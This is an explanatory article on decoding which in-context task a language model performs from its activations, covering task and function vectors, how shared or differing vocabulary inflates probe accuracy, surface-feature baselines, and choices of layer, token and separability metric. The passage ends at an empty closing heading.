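# Reading which in-context task a language model is doing from its activations, and how far shared vocabulary blurs the answer

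## What it means to read a task from a model's activations

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to perform a task it infers from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In one of the paper's illustrations, the prompt pairs a few English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English word, and the model supplies the French. Each example, an input with its answer, counts as one shot. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, and the few-shot prompts for GPT-3 typically had between 10 and 100.

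Since the model's weights stay fixed, the difference between translating and finding antonyms must be in its temporary internal state. Researchers record this state as activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the task from the activations. Probes often score close to 100%, but these scores are hard to interpret because prompts for different tasks usually contain different words, and a probe can do very well by recognising the topic.

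### From a prompt to one vector

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "Q: candy, charismatic, laptop, realize, eel A: laptop". The rule is to return the middle word of five, but "pick the electronic device" fits this single example just as well. Adding seven more lists, each answered with its middle word, makes an 8-shot prompt in which other rules are very unlikely. The prompt then gives a new list and stops at "A:".

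The model first cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Written out, the vector *h* of a token after layer ℓ is

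*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + *m*(ℓ) + *a*(ℓ,1) + … + *a*(ℓ,*J*),

where *m* is the output of the feed-forward block and the *a* terms are the outputs of the layer's *J* attention heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096.

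Every prompt in this format ends with the same colon, so the colon's embedding contains no information about the task. Because only attention moves information between tokens, whatever distinguishes a middle-word prompt from a translation prompt at that colon must have come from the earlier text through attention. The 4,096 numbers that represent the colon halfway through the model's layers are one activation, and they are all that a probe on that layer and token receives.

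Elhage and colleagues believe that a token's residual stream often devotes part of its space to information about other tokens. So attention may have carried the rule to the colon, or just traces of the words in the examples, or a mixture of the two. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from telling these apart, because the 4,096 numbers aren't labelled.

### Probes, held-out data and chance

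The probe has to predict the task identity, meaning which of a fixed set of tasks the prompt belongs to. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. The probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each task, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts these weights and constants while the model stays fixed.

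Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token, using 100 activations per task and holding back a quarter of them for testing. A linear probe that sorts 4,096-dimensional activations into fourteen tasks has more than 57,000 adjustable weights but only 1,050 training activations, 75 per task, so it can fit its training set without having found anything general. Decoding accuracy is therefore measured on the held-out activations, as the share that the probe assigns to the correct task.

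The baseline for accuracy is random guessing, which is right one time in 14 (about 7%) when there are 14 equally common tasks and one time in nine (about 11%) when there are nine. Li and colleagues used sets of both sizes.

Beating the floor is not much of an achievement, though. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Judging whether that is high or low requires knowing what a simpler classifier would have scored. A probe's score can improve even when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

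Alain and Bengio also point out that layers cannot add information about the input that the input lacked. In a few-shot prompt, the text of the examples therefore already contains the information needed to identify the task. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the task label from one particular vector. Whether the model did substantial processing to make that possible depends on how hard the label was to extract from the text itself.

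### When the words give the task away

Some pairs of tasks are easy to tell apart because their prompts use different words. A country-to-capital prompt contains pairs like "Germany" and "Berlin", and an English-to-French prompt contains pairs like "queens" and "reines". A classifier that only detects country names will separate the two almost perfectly, without any information about capitals or translation. It would do equally well if someone scrambled the answers so that Germany went with Lima. Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal this problem, because the held-out country-to-capital prompts contain country names too.

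The tasks "choose the first of five" and "choose the last of five" can have identical inputs, and their answers come from the same pool of words. Given the list "envelope, pasta, cake, toucan, create", the answer is "envelope" for the first task and "create" for the second. Word counts don't distinguish the tasks either, because in both cases the example consists of five list words, one of which appears again after "A:". The tasks differ in how the answer relates to the input, so identifying the task requires comparing the answer with positions in the list. A linear probe that reads only the vector at a single colon is poorly suited to making that comparison itself. If the probe succeeds, it is probably because the model made the comparison earlier and the vector contains the result.

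When tasks use different words, high accuracy is weak evidence that the activation holds a rule, because a probe could reach the same accuracy if the activation held only the topic. High accuracy on tasks that share their vocabulary is much better evidence, provided the tasks don't differ in some other obvious way, such as the length of their answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences in vocabulary may account for part of their probes' success.

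The same worry arises outside few-shot prompts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict what kind of capability a query calls for, including on queries with deliberately misleading wording. On those queries, the probes identified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, while two classifiers that used only the text did so about 62% of the time. Only the difference, about 17 points, should be credited to the activations.

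### Task vectors and function vectors

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. In 2023, two groups independently tested a more direct intervention. They took a vector from a few-shot prompt, inserted it into a run of the model that had no examples, and checked whether the model still performed the task. Their preprints appeared on the same day, according to the project page for one of them, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Most later work on tasks as vectors builds on these two papers.

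Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the name "task vector" from earlier work by Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it for directions in a model's weights. Hendel and colleagues proposed that in-context learning splits into two steps. The early layers compress the examples *S* into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query *x*, so that the model's output is *f*(*x*; θ(*S*)). In an ordinary run the steps are tangled together, because the token that produces the answer can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer. The experiment separates them in this way:

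1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, and save the activation of the last arrow at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, with no examples.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the arrow's activation with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

Step 3 is called patching. If the model now answers "Yellow", the saved activation must have supplied the task, since the second run had no examples to learn from and the first never mentioned corn. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept roughly 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. Patching worked best at a layer around the middle of the network.

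One follow-up test by Hendel and colleagues bears directly on vocabulary. They gave the model examples of returning the last item of a list, patched in a vector from the task of returning the first item, and found that the model returned the first item 78% of the time. The two tasks have the same kind of input, so a vector that held only a topic could hardly have done this. They also take the way the vectors cluster as a sign that the vectors capture the task. Projected onto a plane, the vectors from each task form a distinct cluster, and tasks of the same category sit near one another. This is weaker evidence, because similar words would also bring translation tasks close together.

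Todd and colleagues instead built their vectors by first averaging each attention head's output over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A small set of heads, ten in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, had the largest effect across tasks. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream instead of overwriting anything.

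The shuffled prompts keep all the words and break only the pairing of inputs with answers. Over six tasks, counting only queries that the model could answer with ten correctly paired examples, GPT-J scored 5.5% with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled ones. Vocabulary and format alone therefore helped the model considerably, and would presumably help a probe too. Adding the function vector raised the two scores to 57.5% and 90.8%. Since the shuffled prompts already had the right vocabulary, the rise from 39.1% to 90.8% is hard to explain by topic alone.

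Todd and colleagues tested whether the function vector is little more than a list of likely answers by converting each vector into a ranking of words. The plurals vector favoured plural nouns, and the capitals vector favoured cities. They then built substitute vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each ranking. For antonyms, accuracy on prompts without examples fell from 48.2% with the real vector to 4.8% with the substitute. For capitals, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, with a wide spread between runs. This is roughly what one would expect if vocabulary largely identifies the country-to-capital task, while the antonym vector has to hold information that no short list of words expresses.

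They also found signs that the model represents which word to use partly separately from what to do with it. They added the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten ordinary examples. The method failed for other combinations, including those involving antonyms.

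How task vectors arise and encode a task remains poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Li and colleagues distinguish between task representations that a probe can merely identify and transferable ones, which make the model do the task when patched into a prompt without examples. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report perfect probe accuracy at positions where patching a single activation never transferred the task. The reverse mismatch also occurs, at least for answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found function vectors that steered a model to correct answers that the model's own output layer could not read from any intermediate activation.

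### Why it matters whether a probe reads the task

A probe that identified the task itself would help explain how a model uses examples to produce its behaviour. It would also be useful for monitoring, because the model already computes the activations and the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they report performance comparable to monitoring with a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in user-facing versions of Gemini.

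In the setting Kramár and colleagues studied, requests to attack a system look very much like the common and valuable requests to defend one, so a probe that had only learned to detect security vocabulary would flag both. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones, so a good score on familiar data does not guarantee a good score on the prompts that users actually send.

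In-context tasks are also harder to read because the same task can be presented in different forms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that demonstrate a task with prompts that state it, such as an instruction to map a country to its capital. They identified the 20 most influential attention heads for each form. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, only four heads appeared on both lists. A monitor that learned to recognise a task from worked examples might well miss the same task when a user gives it as an instruction.

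## Choosing tasks that differ in rule and not in words

A probe learns whatever separates its training prompts, so the choice of tasks limits what its score can show. Two tasks with different rules can have the same input words, answer words, list length, answer length, prompt format and final query.

Two tasks in the collection that Todd and colleagues built for their work on function vectors share almost all their words. The next-item task pairs "Monday" with "Tuesday" and "December" with "January", and the previous-item task reverses the same pairs. Days, months and letters wrap round, so each one appears as both an input and an answer in both tasks. The numbers don't wrap round, so the lowest number can be an answer only in the previous-item task.

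Two other tasks in the same collection have a larger difference in their inputs. In one, the model picks the only verb from a list of adjectives, and in the other, it picks the only adjective from a list of verbs. The format, list lengths and two kinds of word are the same, but a five-word list has one verb and four adjectives in the first task and four verbs and one adjective in the second, so counting is enough to tell the tasks apart. For the translation tasks, Todd and colleagues removed cognates from the word lists, presumably so that the model couldn't succeed by copying the English word. This also makes the answers look less like English, so translation is easier to distinguish by vocabulary from tasks with English answers, such as antonyms.

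### Fourteen simple tasks and nine list operations

Li and colleagues took nine of their 14 simple tasks from that collection and added five that involve counting, word length or position. The tasks use three kinds of input:

- **Single words or names.** The model gives the antonym ("true" → "false"), the French translation ("queens" → "reines"), the number of letters ("negotiate" → "9"), the capital of a country or the maker of a product ("Windows XP" → "Microsoft").
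- **Lists of three that mix colours with animals, or fruit with animals.** The model picks out the colour ("blue, dolphin, swan" → "blue"), counts the colours ("snake, gold, indigo" → "two") or gives the colour's position ("monkey, oryx, white" → "third"). Three more tasks do the same with fruit.
- **Lists of five unrelated words.** The model returns the first, the middle or the last word.

All 14 tasks use the same "Q:" and "A:" format. Most have 512 question–answer pairs, but there are only 197 countries, so nearly every country in a probe's test prompts is likely to appear in its training prompts too.

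To reduce this problem, Li and colleagues also ran their probes on nine list operations with shared vocabulary. Three are the choose-one-of-five tasks from the simple set, and the other six come from a second collection with longer answers. Sorted by the number of words in the input and the answer, they look like this:

| Words in → words out | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 → 1 | return the first word; the middle word; the last word |
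| 3 → 2 | return the first and last words |
| 5 → 3 | return the first, middle and last words |
| 3 → 3 | reverse the list; shift the list |
| 5 → 5 | reverse the list; shift the list |

Shifting moves the first word to the end, so "piano, cougar, jackfruit" becomes "cougar, jackfruit, piano". Topic doesn't help distinguish these nine tasks, because the lists all mix unrelated everyday words. Length still helps a great deal, and a model can encode that the answers so far have had five words each without representing reversal.

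### How far surface features can go

To quantify this, suppose a classifier knows what kinds of words occur in the inputs and answers, and how many, but not how any answer relates to its input. It can sort the tasks into groups that look alike on the surface, but it has to guess within each group.

With *n* tasks and equally many prompts for each, a group of *g* tasks contains a share *g*/*n* of the prompts, and guesses within that group are right 1/*g* of the time. The group therefore adds (*g*/*n*) × (1/*g*) = 1/*n* to the overall accuracy, whatever its size. With *G* groups,

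surface baseline = *G*/*n*.

The papers don't report this figure, so the values below are calculated from their task tables, assuming that the classifier never mistakes one group for another.

Among the 14 simple tasks, only the three choose-one-of-five tasks look alike in both inputs and answers. Picking out a colour, counting colours and locating a colour have similar inputs, but their answers are words like "blue", "two" and "third". The 14 tasks therefore form 12 distinguishable groups, which gives a surface baseline of 12/14, or 86%, against a chance level of 7%. Much of that accuracy comes from the answers, since a classifier given only the inputs would form about six groups (ordinary English words, countries, products, colour lists, fruit lists and five-word lists) and score around 43%.

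A probe's average score on the 14 tasks can therefore hide how well it does on the three that share a surface. Suppose the average is 95%, and the probe makes no mistakes on the 11 tasks that have a surface of their own. Then its accuracy on the other three must be (0.95 × 14 − 11)/3, or about 77%, where guessing would give 33%. This is the only part of the result that surface features can't explain. Even if the probe scored perfectly, only these three tasks would provide good evidence that the model represents the rule.

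Surface features sort the nine list operations into five groups, which gives a surface baseline of 5/9, or 56%, against a chance level of 11%. Input length alone would separate two groups (22%), and answer length alone four (44%). So tasks that share a vocabulary can still differ in other surface features. The list operations are a big improvement on the simple tasks, but if a probe scored 56% on them, five times chance, that would not be evidence that it had read any rule.

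The baseline also depends on how much of the prompt comes before the token. At the first "A:", no answer has appeared yet and only the length of the first list can help, so the baseline is 22%. It rises to 56% once the prompt contains one complete example. Decoding accuracy should therefore jump after the first example whether the probe reads lengths or rules.

### Keeping the query fixed

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different layers separate tasks, using two sets of five tasks. In the letter-to-letter set, the model has to copy a letter, capitalise it, or give the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places on. All five tasks use the same query, so the model can identify the task only from the examples. The correct answer to the query "c" is "d" after "a → b, b → c", and "C" after "a → A, b → B". In the other set, which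 contains simple tasks, a query such as "Germany" is almost enough to identify the task.

The inputs are lower-case letters in every task, and so are the answers, except in the capitalising task. Letter case therefore separates that task from the other four but doesn't distinguish those four from each other, which gives a surface baseline of 40%, where chance is 20%. The ends of the alphabet might give a further small clue, because "a" has no previous letter unless the alphabet wraps round.

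The list-to-element tasks of Jiang and colleagues do worse, although they also share an input vocabulary. For the list [a, b, c], the answers are "a" (first), "c" (last), "3" (length), "A" (first, capitalised) and "C" (last, capitalised). Two tasks have lower-case answers, two have capitals and one has digits, which makes three groups out of five, or 60%.

Some rules can't go into a matched set, and there is no good way to repair the length task so that it fits. Its answers have to be numbers, and if every list had the same length, the answer would never change and the model could repeat it.

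### Sentences and binary numbers

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) made the inputs of their tasks alike so that differences between the inputs couldn't produce a high score. They built two families of six tasks.

In the first family of tasks, the model reads a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and returns the first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun, depending on the task. Every sentence contains all six parts of speech, so any sentence can serve in any task. For "She quickly signed the new contract with them", the answer could be "contract", "new", "signed", "quickly", "with" or "She".

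The inputs match about as well as they could, but the answers don't. Every answer in the pronoun task, for example, is one of English's few pronouns. A classifier that recognised parts of speech could name almost every task from the answers, so the surface baseline is close to 100%. Knowing that the answers are all pronouns seems to be most of what there is to know about the pronoun task, so this set can't separate a rule from a type of answer. Comparing "return the first noun" with "return the last noun" would separate them, since the answers would be nouns either way.

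The second family applies a logical operator to two 5-digit binary numbers, digit by digit. For 01101 and 00111, AND gives 00101 (a one where both numbers have a one), OR gives 01111 (a one where at least one of them does) and XOR gives 01010 (a one where they differ). NAND, NOR and XNOR give the same results with every digit flipped. All six tasks have the same inputs, output symbols and answer length. They seem to form a single group, so the surface baseline would be at chance, 17%.

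However, the operators produce ones at different rates. With random inputs, a quarter of the answer digits are ones for AND and NOR, half for XOR and XNOR, and three quarters for OR and NAND. A classifier that only counted ones could sort the six operators into three groups and score up to 50%. Han and colleagues normally gave the model four examples, which contain 20 answer digits. With 20 digits the counts overlap somewhat, and the best thresholds would score about 42%. Using the same symbols in every task is therefore not enough if their frequencies differ. Comparing AND only with NOR, OR only with NAND, and XOR only with XNOR would remove this clue.

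Han and colleagues also added a class with no rule to each family. Its prompts look like a task, but each answer is a random string of digits or a random word from the sentence. If a model's activations for XOR overlap with those for random answers, the model has probably not worked out that the rule is XOR.

They point out that a task can look very distinct simply because the others in the set are nothing like it, so they recommend sets of "semantically similar, confusing tasks". They are also wary of one of their own experiments, in which the prompts stated the rule. The probe could tell the operators apart even in the first layers, and they suspect it was responding to differences in the text, since a prompt that contains the word "AND" is easy to recognise whether or not the model can compute that operator.

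### Thirty tasks that differ in one number

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a cleaner design in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. Each of their 30 tasks adds a fixed number *k*, from 1 to 30, to an input between 1 and 100. If *k* is 7, a prompt with two examples might read "12→19#40→47#3→", though they normally gave five. All 30 tasks use the same format and the same range of inputs.

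Hu and colleagues chose addition because, in tasks like product–company, the query alone can suggest the answer. Someone given "iPhone 5" and no examples could reasonably guess "apple", so it's hard to know whether a model has extracted a rule from the examples or relied on what it associates with the query. The query "3" has no such association with 7, so the model has to infer *k*, the number being added, from the examples.

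Even these tasks don't match perfectly on the surface. The answers run from *k* + 1 to *k* + 100, so an answer of 125 rules out every *k* below 25. But all 30 tasks can produce the answers from 31 to 101, which are 71 of the 100 possible answers for any given *k*. A classifier that used only the size of the answers would beat the 3% chance level but still be wrong on the great majority of prompts.

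Because the tasks are all so similar, success on this set would show that an activation carries the value of *k*, but not that the model represents translation, sorting and addition as distinct tasks.

### A recipe for a stricter set

In a stricter set, the tasks have the same list length, answer length and queries, and differ only in the rule. Lists of five unrelated words are a convenient starting point, and building the set from them takes five steps.

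1. **Fix the inputs.** Use words that are each a single token, as Todd and colleagues did for antonyms, and don't repeat a word within a list. Every list then takes up the same number of tokens, and the colon before the answer falls at the same place in every prompt.

2. **Choose rules with interchangeable answers.** One option is to return the first, second, third, fourth or fifth word. Another is to rearrange the whole list, which allows 119 different rules even without counting plain copying. Rearrangement is the stricter option, because each answer contains exactly the words of its list whatever the rule is. Reversing and shifting five words, from the set of Li and colleagues, already make up such a pair.

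3. **Reuse the inputs and the query.** Draw eight lists and a query once, then write one prompt for each rule. The resulting prompts are identical except for the eight answers. This also keeps accidents of sampling, such as an unusual number of animals in one task's lists, from becoming a clue.

4. **Check that the examples fit only one rule.** The pair "blue, dolphin, swan" → "blue" fits both "pick the colour" and "pick the first word".

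5. **Drop rules that the model can't follow.** Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J did no better than guessing when it had to choose the alphabetically first word of a list. A probe's failure on such a task would say little, since there may be no rule in the activation to find.

The five choose-a-word tasks form one surface group, so the baseline is 20%, the same as chance. Accuracy above that would have to come from the relation between answers and inputs, or from a clue the designer overlooked. Running a classifier on the text alone is one way to look for such a clue.

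The format of the answers needs as much attention as their length. Several of the eight tasks that Cheng and Zhang used have a recognisable answer format, such as "CAT" for capitalising, "10" for doubling 5, and "positive" for the sentiment of "happy". They also made variants that change only how the model writes the answer, such as adding a full stop to the capitalised word or giving a word's length as "five" instead of "5". Patching did not carry over between these variants, which suggests that such details affect the model's internal state. A probe could probably tell the variants apart too, and anyone who took its accuracy as evidence that it distinguishes operations would be counting one operation as two.

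Step 4 is easy to neglect because an ambiguous example is still correct. If both inputs are 11010, the answer 11010 is right for both AND and OR. Averaged over the six operators, a single example with random digits fits more than one operator about a third of the time. Four examples together do so less than 1% of the time. When two tasks produce the same text, no probe can distinguish them, so a low score wouldn't show that the model had failed to represent the rule.

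Ambiguity also affects the model's answers. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes an experiment with two pools of examples, one that several rules could explain and one that points more strongly to a single rule. The prompt template, test queries and number of examples were the same for both pools. On both tasks, the model was more accurate with the second pool, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. Adding more examples is therefore a poor remedy for ambiguity if they all fit the same several rules.

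The recipe works best for list operations and is much harder to apply to tasks that depend on meaning. English–French translation, for example, can't share its answers with the antonym task. Antonyms and synonyms are a better pair. Todd and colleagues took both from the same source and kept 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs, all made up of single-token English words. Using only the inputs that occur in both lists would make the two tasks almost as well matched as the list operations, but their sets of answers would still need checking.

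When existing tasks can't be rewritten, researchers can still match the comparisons. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) does this for visual puzzles, where the model has to work out how an input grid turns into an output grid. It tests whether a puzzle's representation is closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action. Puzzles that share an action also tend to look alike, so in the controlled comparisons the two candidates must come from the same family of layouts, and the actions must be equally frequent. Some controls also account for how similar the input grids look, or the input and output grids together. This method controls only for similarities that someone has thought to measure, whereas prompts with the same inputs and query differ only in their answers.

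## Choosing the layer, the token, the classifier and the score

Once the tasks are fixed, researchers have to decide which activations to record and how to measure whether they differ between tasks. An 8-shot prompt in the "Q:" and "A:" format contains nine questions, counting the final query. Each question comes with the same five format tokens in every prompt: "Q", its colon, a line break, "A" and its colon. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 1,440 combinations of layer and token, or cells, and each could have its own probe.

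### The token

The answer tokens are a poor place to look for the task. In "Q: Germany A: Berlin", the activation at "Berlin" starts out as the embedding of that word, so a probe could identify the country-to-capital task by learning to recognise the names of capitals. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a token's identity can be read from its activation at each layer. Linear classifiers identified the token with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Their accuracy fell towards the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

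A word's tokens also carry information about its spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, placed words in a sentence that included no question about them, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and trained linear probes on the word's own tokens. In all 16 models they tested, the probes identified the word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter better than simple predictors given only information such as its length. About 70% of that advantage was present in the embedding, before any layer had processed the word.

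Format tokens avoid this problem because they are the same for every task, but attention can still bring them information about nearby words. Acharya and colleagues found a bump in probe accuracy about a tenth of the way through the layers, at the token where the model was about to answer. The bump was similar in models of every size. They suggest that one plausible explanation is that attention carries a word's spelling to the token next to it.

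A format token's position can also be a clue to the task. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" of a model's activations have disproportionately high variance and correlate strongly with absolute position and punctuation. Among the nine list operations, longer lists and answers put the next "Q" further along in the prompt. Worked examples that turn five words into one or three into three have six words in total, while those for the other tasks have five, eight or ten. Position alone could therefore sort the nine tasks into roughly four groups, enough for 44% accuracy, although words that split into several tokens would blur the boundaries.

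The model also uses each activation to predict what comes next. After eight countries, the activation at the colon following "Q" presumably encodes a prediction that another country comes next. The colon after "A" comes just before the answer, and in late layers its activation increasingly reflects the coming answer. Jiang and colleagues showed this by applying the model's final output step to activations from intermediate layers, and the later layers gave the right answer much more often. A probe on a late layer may therefore detect the kind of answer the model is about to give. Using the same query and pool of answers for every task weakens this clue.

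Han and colleagues record activations at the last token before the answer, as do Jiang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues compare all five format tokens. *Decoding In-Context Learning* (Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues, 2023) combines the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one vector by taking the average or the maximum in each dimension. That suits a study of how whole prompts change as examples are added, but it would be a bad choice for comparing rules, because the vector would also reflect the identity of every word in the prompt.

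### The layer

It's hard to know in advance which layer will separate the tasks best, so researchers usually train a probe at many layers and plot the accuracy of each. The whole curve is informative, but reporting its highest point as the probe's accuracy is misleading, because that point is partly due to luck.

Suppose that 100 probes for the nine list operations all have a true accuracy of 56%, the surface baseline, and that each is tested on 225 activations. Each measured score then has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 64% on average, and one cell would appear to hold information about the rule. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but the best score is still biased upward. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* discusses the general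 error of using the same data to select something and then to test it, under the name "circular analysis" or "double dipping".

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the size of the effect in models of brain recordings. They chose a layer on separate validation data, scored it once on the test data, and calculated

selection penalty = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data).

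The penalty averaged 0.034 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, and reached 0.191 in one case. Acharya and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models and found a penalty of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In some of the brain-recording benchmarks behind the larger figures, the validation and test data come from different people, so the best layer may actually differ between the two sets. For prompts that all come from the same generator, the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

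Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on data that play no part in the final score. With few examples, they often use nested cross-validation, which splits the data randomly many times, each time choosing the layer using only the training part and then scoring it on the test part. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this to 444 programming tasks. The most common choice was layer 30, in 16 of the 50 splits, followed by layer 29 in 13, so it would have been too precise to say that the information is "at layer 30".

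It also helps to choose the layer by a criterion other than probe accuracy, so that high accuracy there isn't a result of searching for it. Li and colleagues report probe accuracy for every cell, but their main comparison of tokens uses the layer where patching works best. They find that layer with 50 development queries per task, trying every third layer in the two smaller Gemma 3 models and every sixth in the largest.

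Han and colleagues pick the layer with the highest separability score and report that score. In principle this inflates the result, but probably not by much. With six tasks and 100 activations per task, the score's standard deviation is at most about 2 points, so choosing the best of even 32 independent layers would inflate the score by only about 4 points on average.

### Four ways to measure separability

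Let *h* be an activation and μ(*t*) the mean activation for task *t*.

**The linear probe**, with weights *w*(*t*) and a constant *b*(*t*) for each task, calculates the probability of task *t* as

*p*(*t* | *h*) = exp(*w*(*t*)·*h* + *b*(*t*)) / Σₛ exp(*w*(*s*)·*h* + *b*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all tasks *s*. Its answer is the task with the highest probability. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*(correct task | *h*), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trains its decoder of task identity with the same loss.

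A probe's accuracy depends on both what the activations contain and how well the probe learns its weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers.

**The nearest-centroid rule** assigns an activation to the task with the closest mean:

predicted task = the *t* that minimises ‖*h* − μ(*t*)‖².

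This is also a linear rule. Expanding the square gives ‖*h*‖² − 2μ(*t*)·*h* + ‖μ(*t*)‖², and the first term is the same for every task, so the comparison depends only on weighted sums of the numbers in *h*. Unlike the trained probe, it takes its weights directly from the means, so it can't learn to ignore a dimension that varies a lot for irrelevant reasons. It is faster because a formula gives the weights without any training, which is why *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related probe based on class means to sweep all 32 layers of a model.

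**Task Decodability**, the score that Han and colleagues introduced, has no weights at all. They collect 100 activations for each task. For each one, they find the 10 nearest among all the others and take a majority vote of those neighbours' tasks:

Task Decodability = (number of activations whose neighbours vote for the correct task) / (number of activations).

The chance level is the same as for a probe. This score can detect tasks whose activations form several separate clumps, which a single mean would describe poorly. But it relies on distance in all dimensions at once.

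**Task-Distance Normalized Variance**, or TDNV, is a ratio instead of an accuracy, and lower values mean better separation. Jiang and colleagues first calculate how widely each task's activations scatter around their mean:

var(*t*) = the average of ‖*h* − μ(*t*)‖² over the activations of task *t*.

They then compare this scatter with the distance between the means:

TDNV = Σ [var(*t*) + var(*t*′)] / (2‖μ(*t*) − μ(*t*′)‖²),

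where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks. They use 100 prompts for each task, normally with 15 examples per prompt, and calculate TDNV separately at each layer. The layer with the lowest value coincided with the one where patching worked best, so TDNV can find that layer without patching each one in turn.

TDNV is a sum over ordered pairs of tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks. Five tasks form 20 ordered pairs and 14 tasks form 182, so the same quality of separation gives a value about nine times as large for the 14 tasks. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs makes the values easier to compare.

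TDNV also has no obvious chance level, but one can be calculated. If two samples of 100 activations come from the same task, their means will differ slightly by chance. The squared distance between the means will be about 2/100 of the variance, which gives a ratio of about 50. With 100 activations per task, a value near 50 for a pair of tasks therefore means that no difference was detected, and a true ratio far above 50 would be hard to tell from no difference.

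### How much data a probe needs

Li and colleagues use these settings for every probe:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Activations per task, for each layer and token | 100 |
| Share held out for testing | 25% |
| Passes through the training data (epochs) | 20 |
| Activations per update (batch size) | 256 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.01 |

The 14 simple tasks have 1,050 activations for training and 350 for testing, and the nine list operations have 675 and 225. Each pass through the larger training set takes five updates, so training takes about 100 updates in total, or about 60 for the list operations. This is a short training run, and the same settings may suit some layers better than others, since Li and colleagues note that activations in Gemma 3 models grow in magnitude through the layers. A low score could therefore mean that the probe needed more training.

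A probe can fit its training set without finding anything general, because the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 675 million embedding parameters for the 4-billion-parameter model, 1,012 million for the 12-billion one and 1,416 million for the 27-billion one. Dividing these by the vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a figure from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), gives vectors of roughly 2,600, 3,900 and 5,400 dimensions.

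A linear rule can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions, as long as the points don't line up in some special way. For example, a straight line can separate the three corners of a triangle however they are labelled. A linear probe could therefore fit all 1,050 training activations perfectly even if the task labels were random.

A low held-out score can be ambiguous because the probe may have had too few training examples. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which probes a model's 5,376-dimensional activations, more training data raised the score on one control test from 0.394 with about 218 items to 0.621 with about 421 and 0.752 with about 852. Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of training examples would show whether a probe for task identity is still improving.

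### What a perfect score establishes

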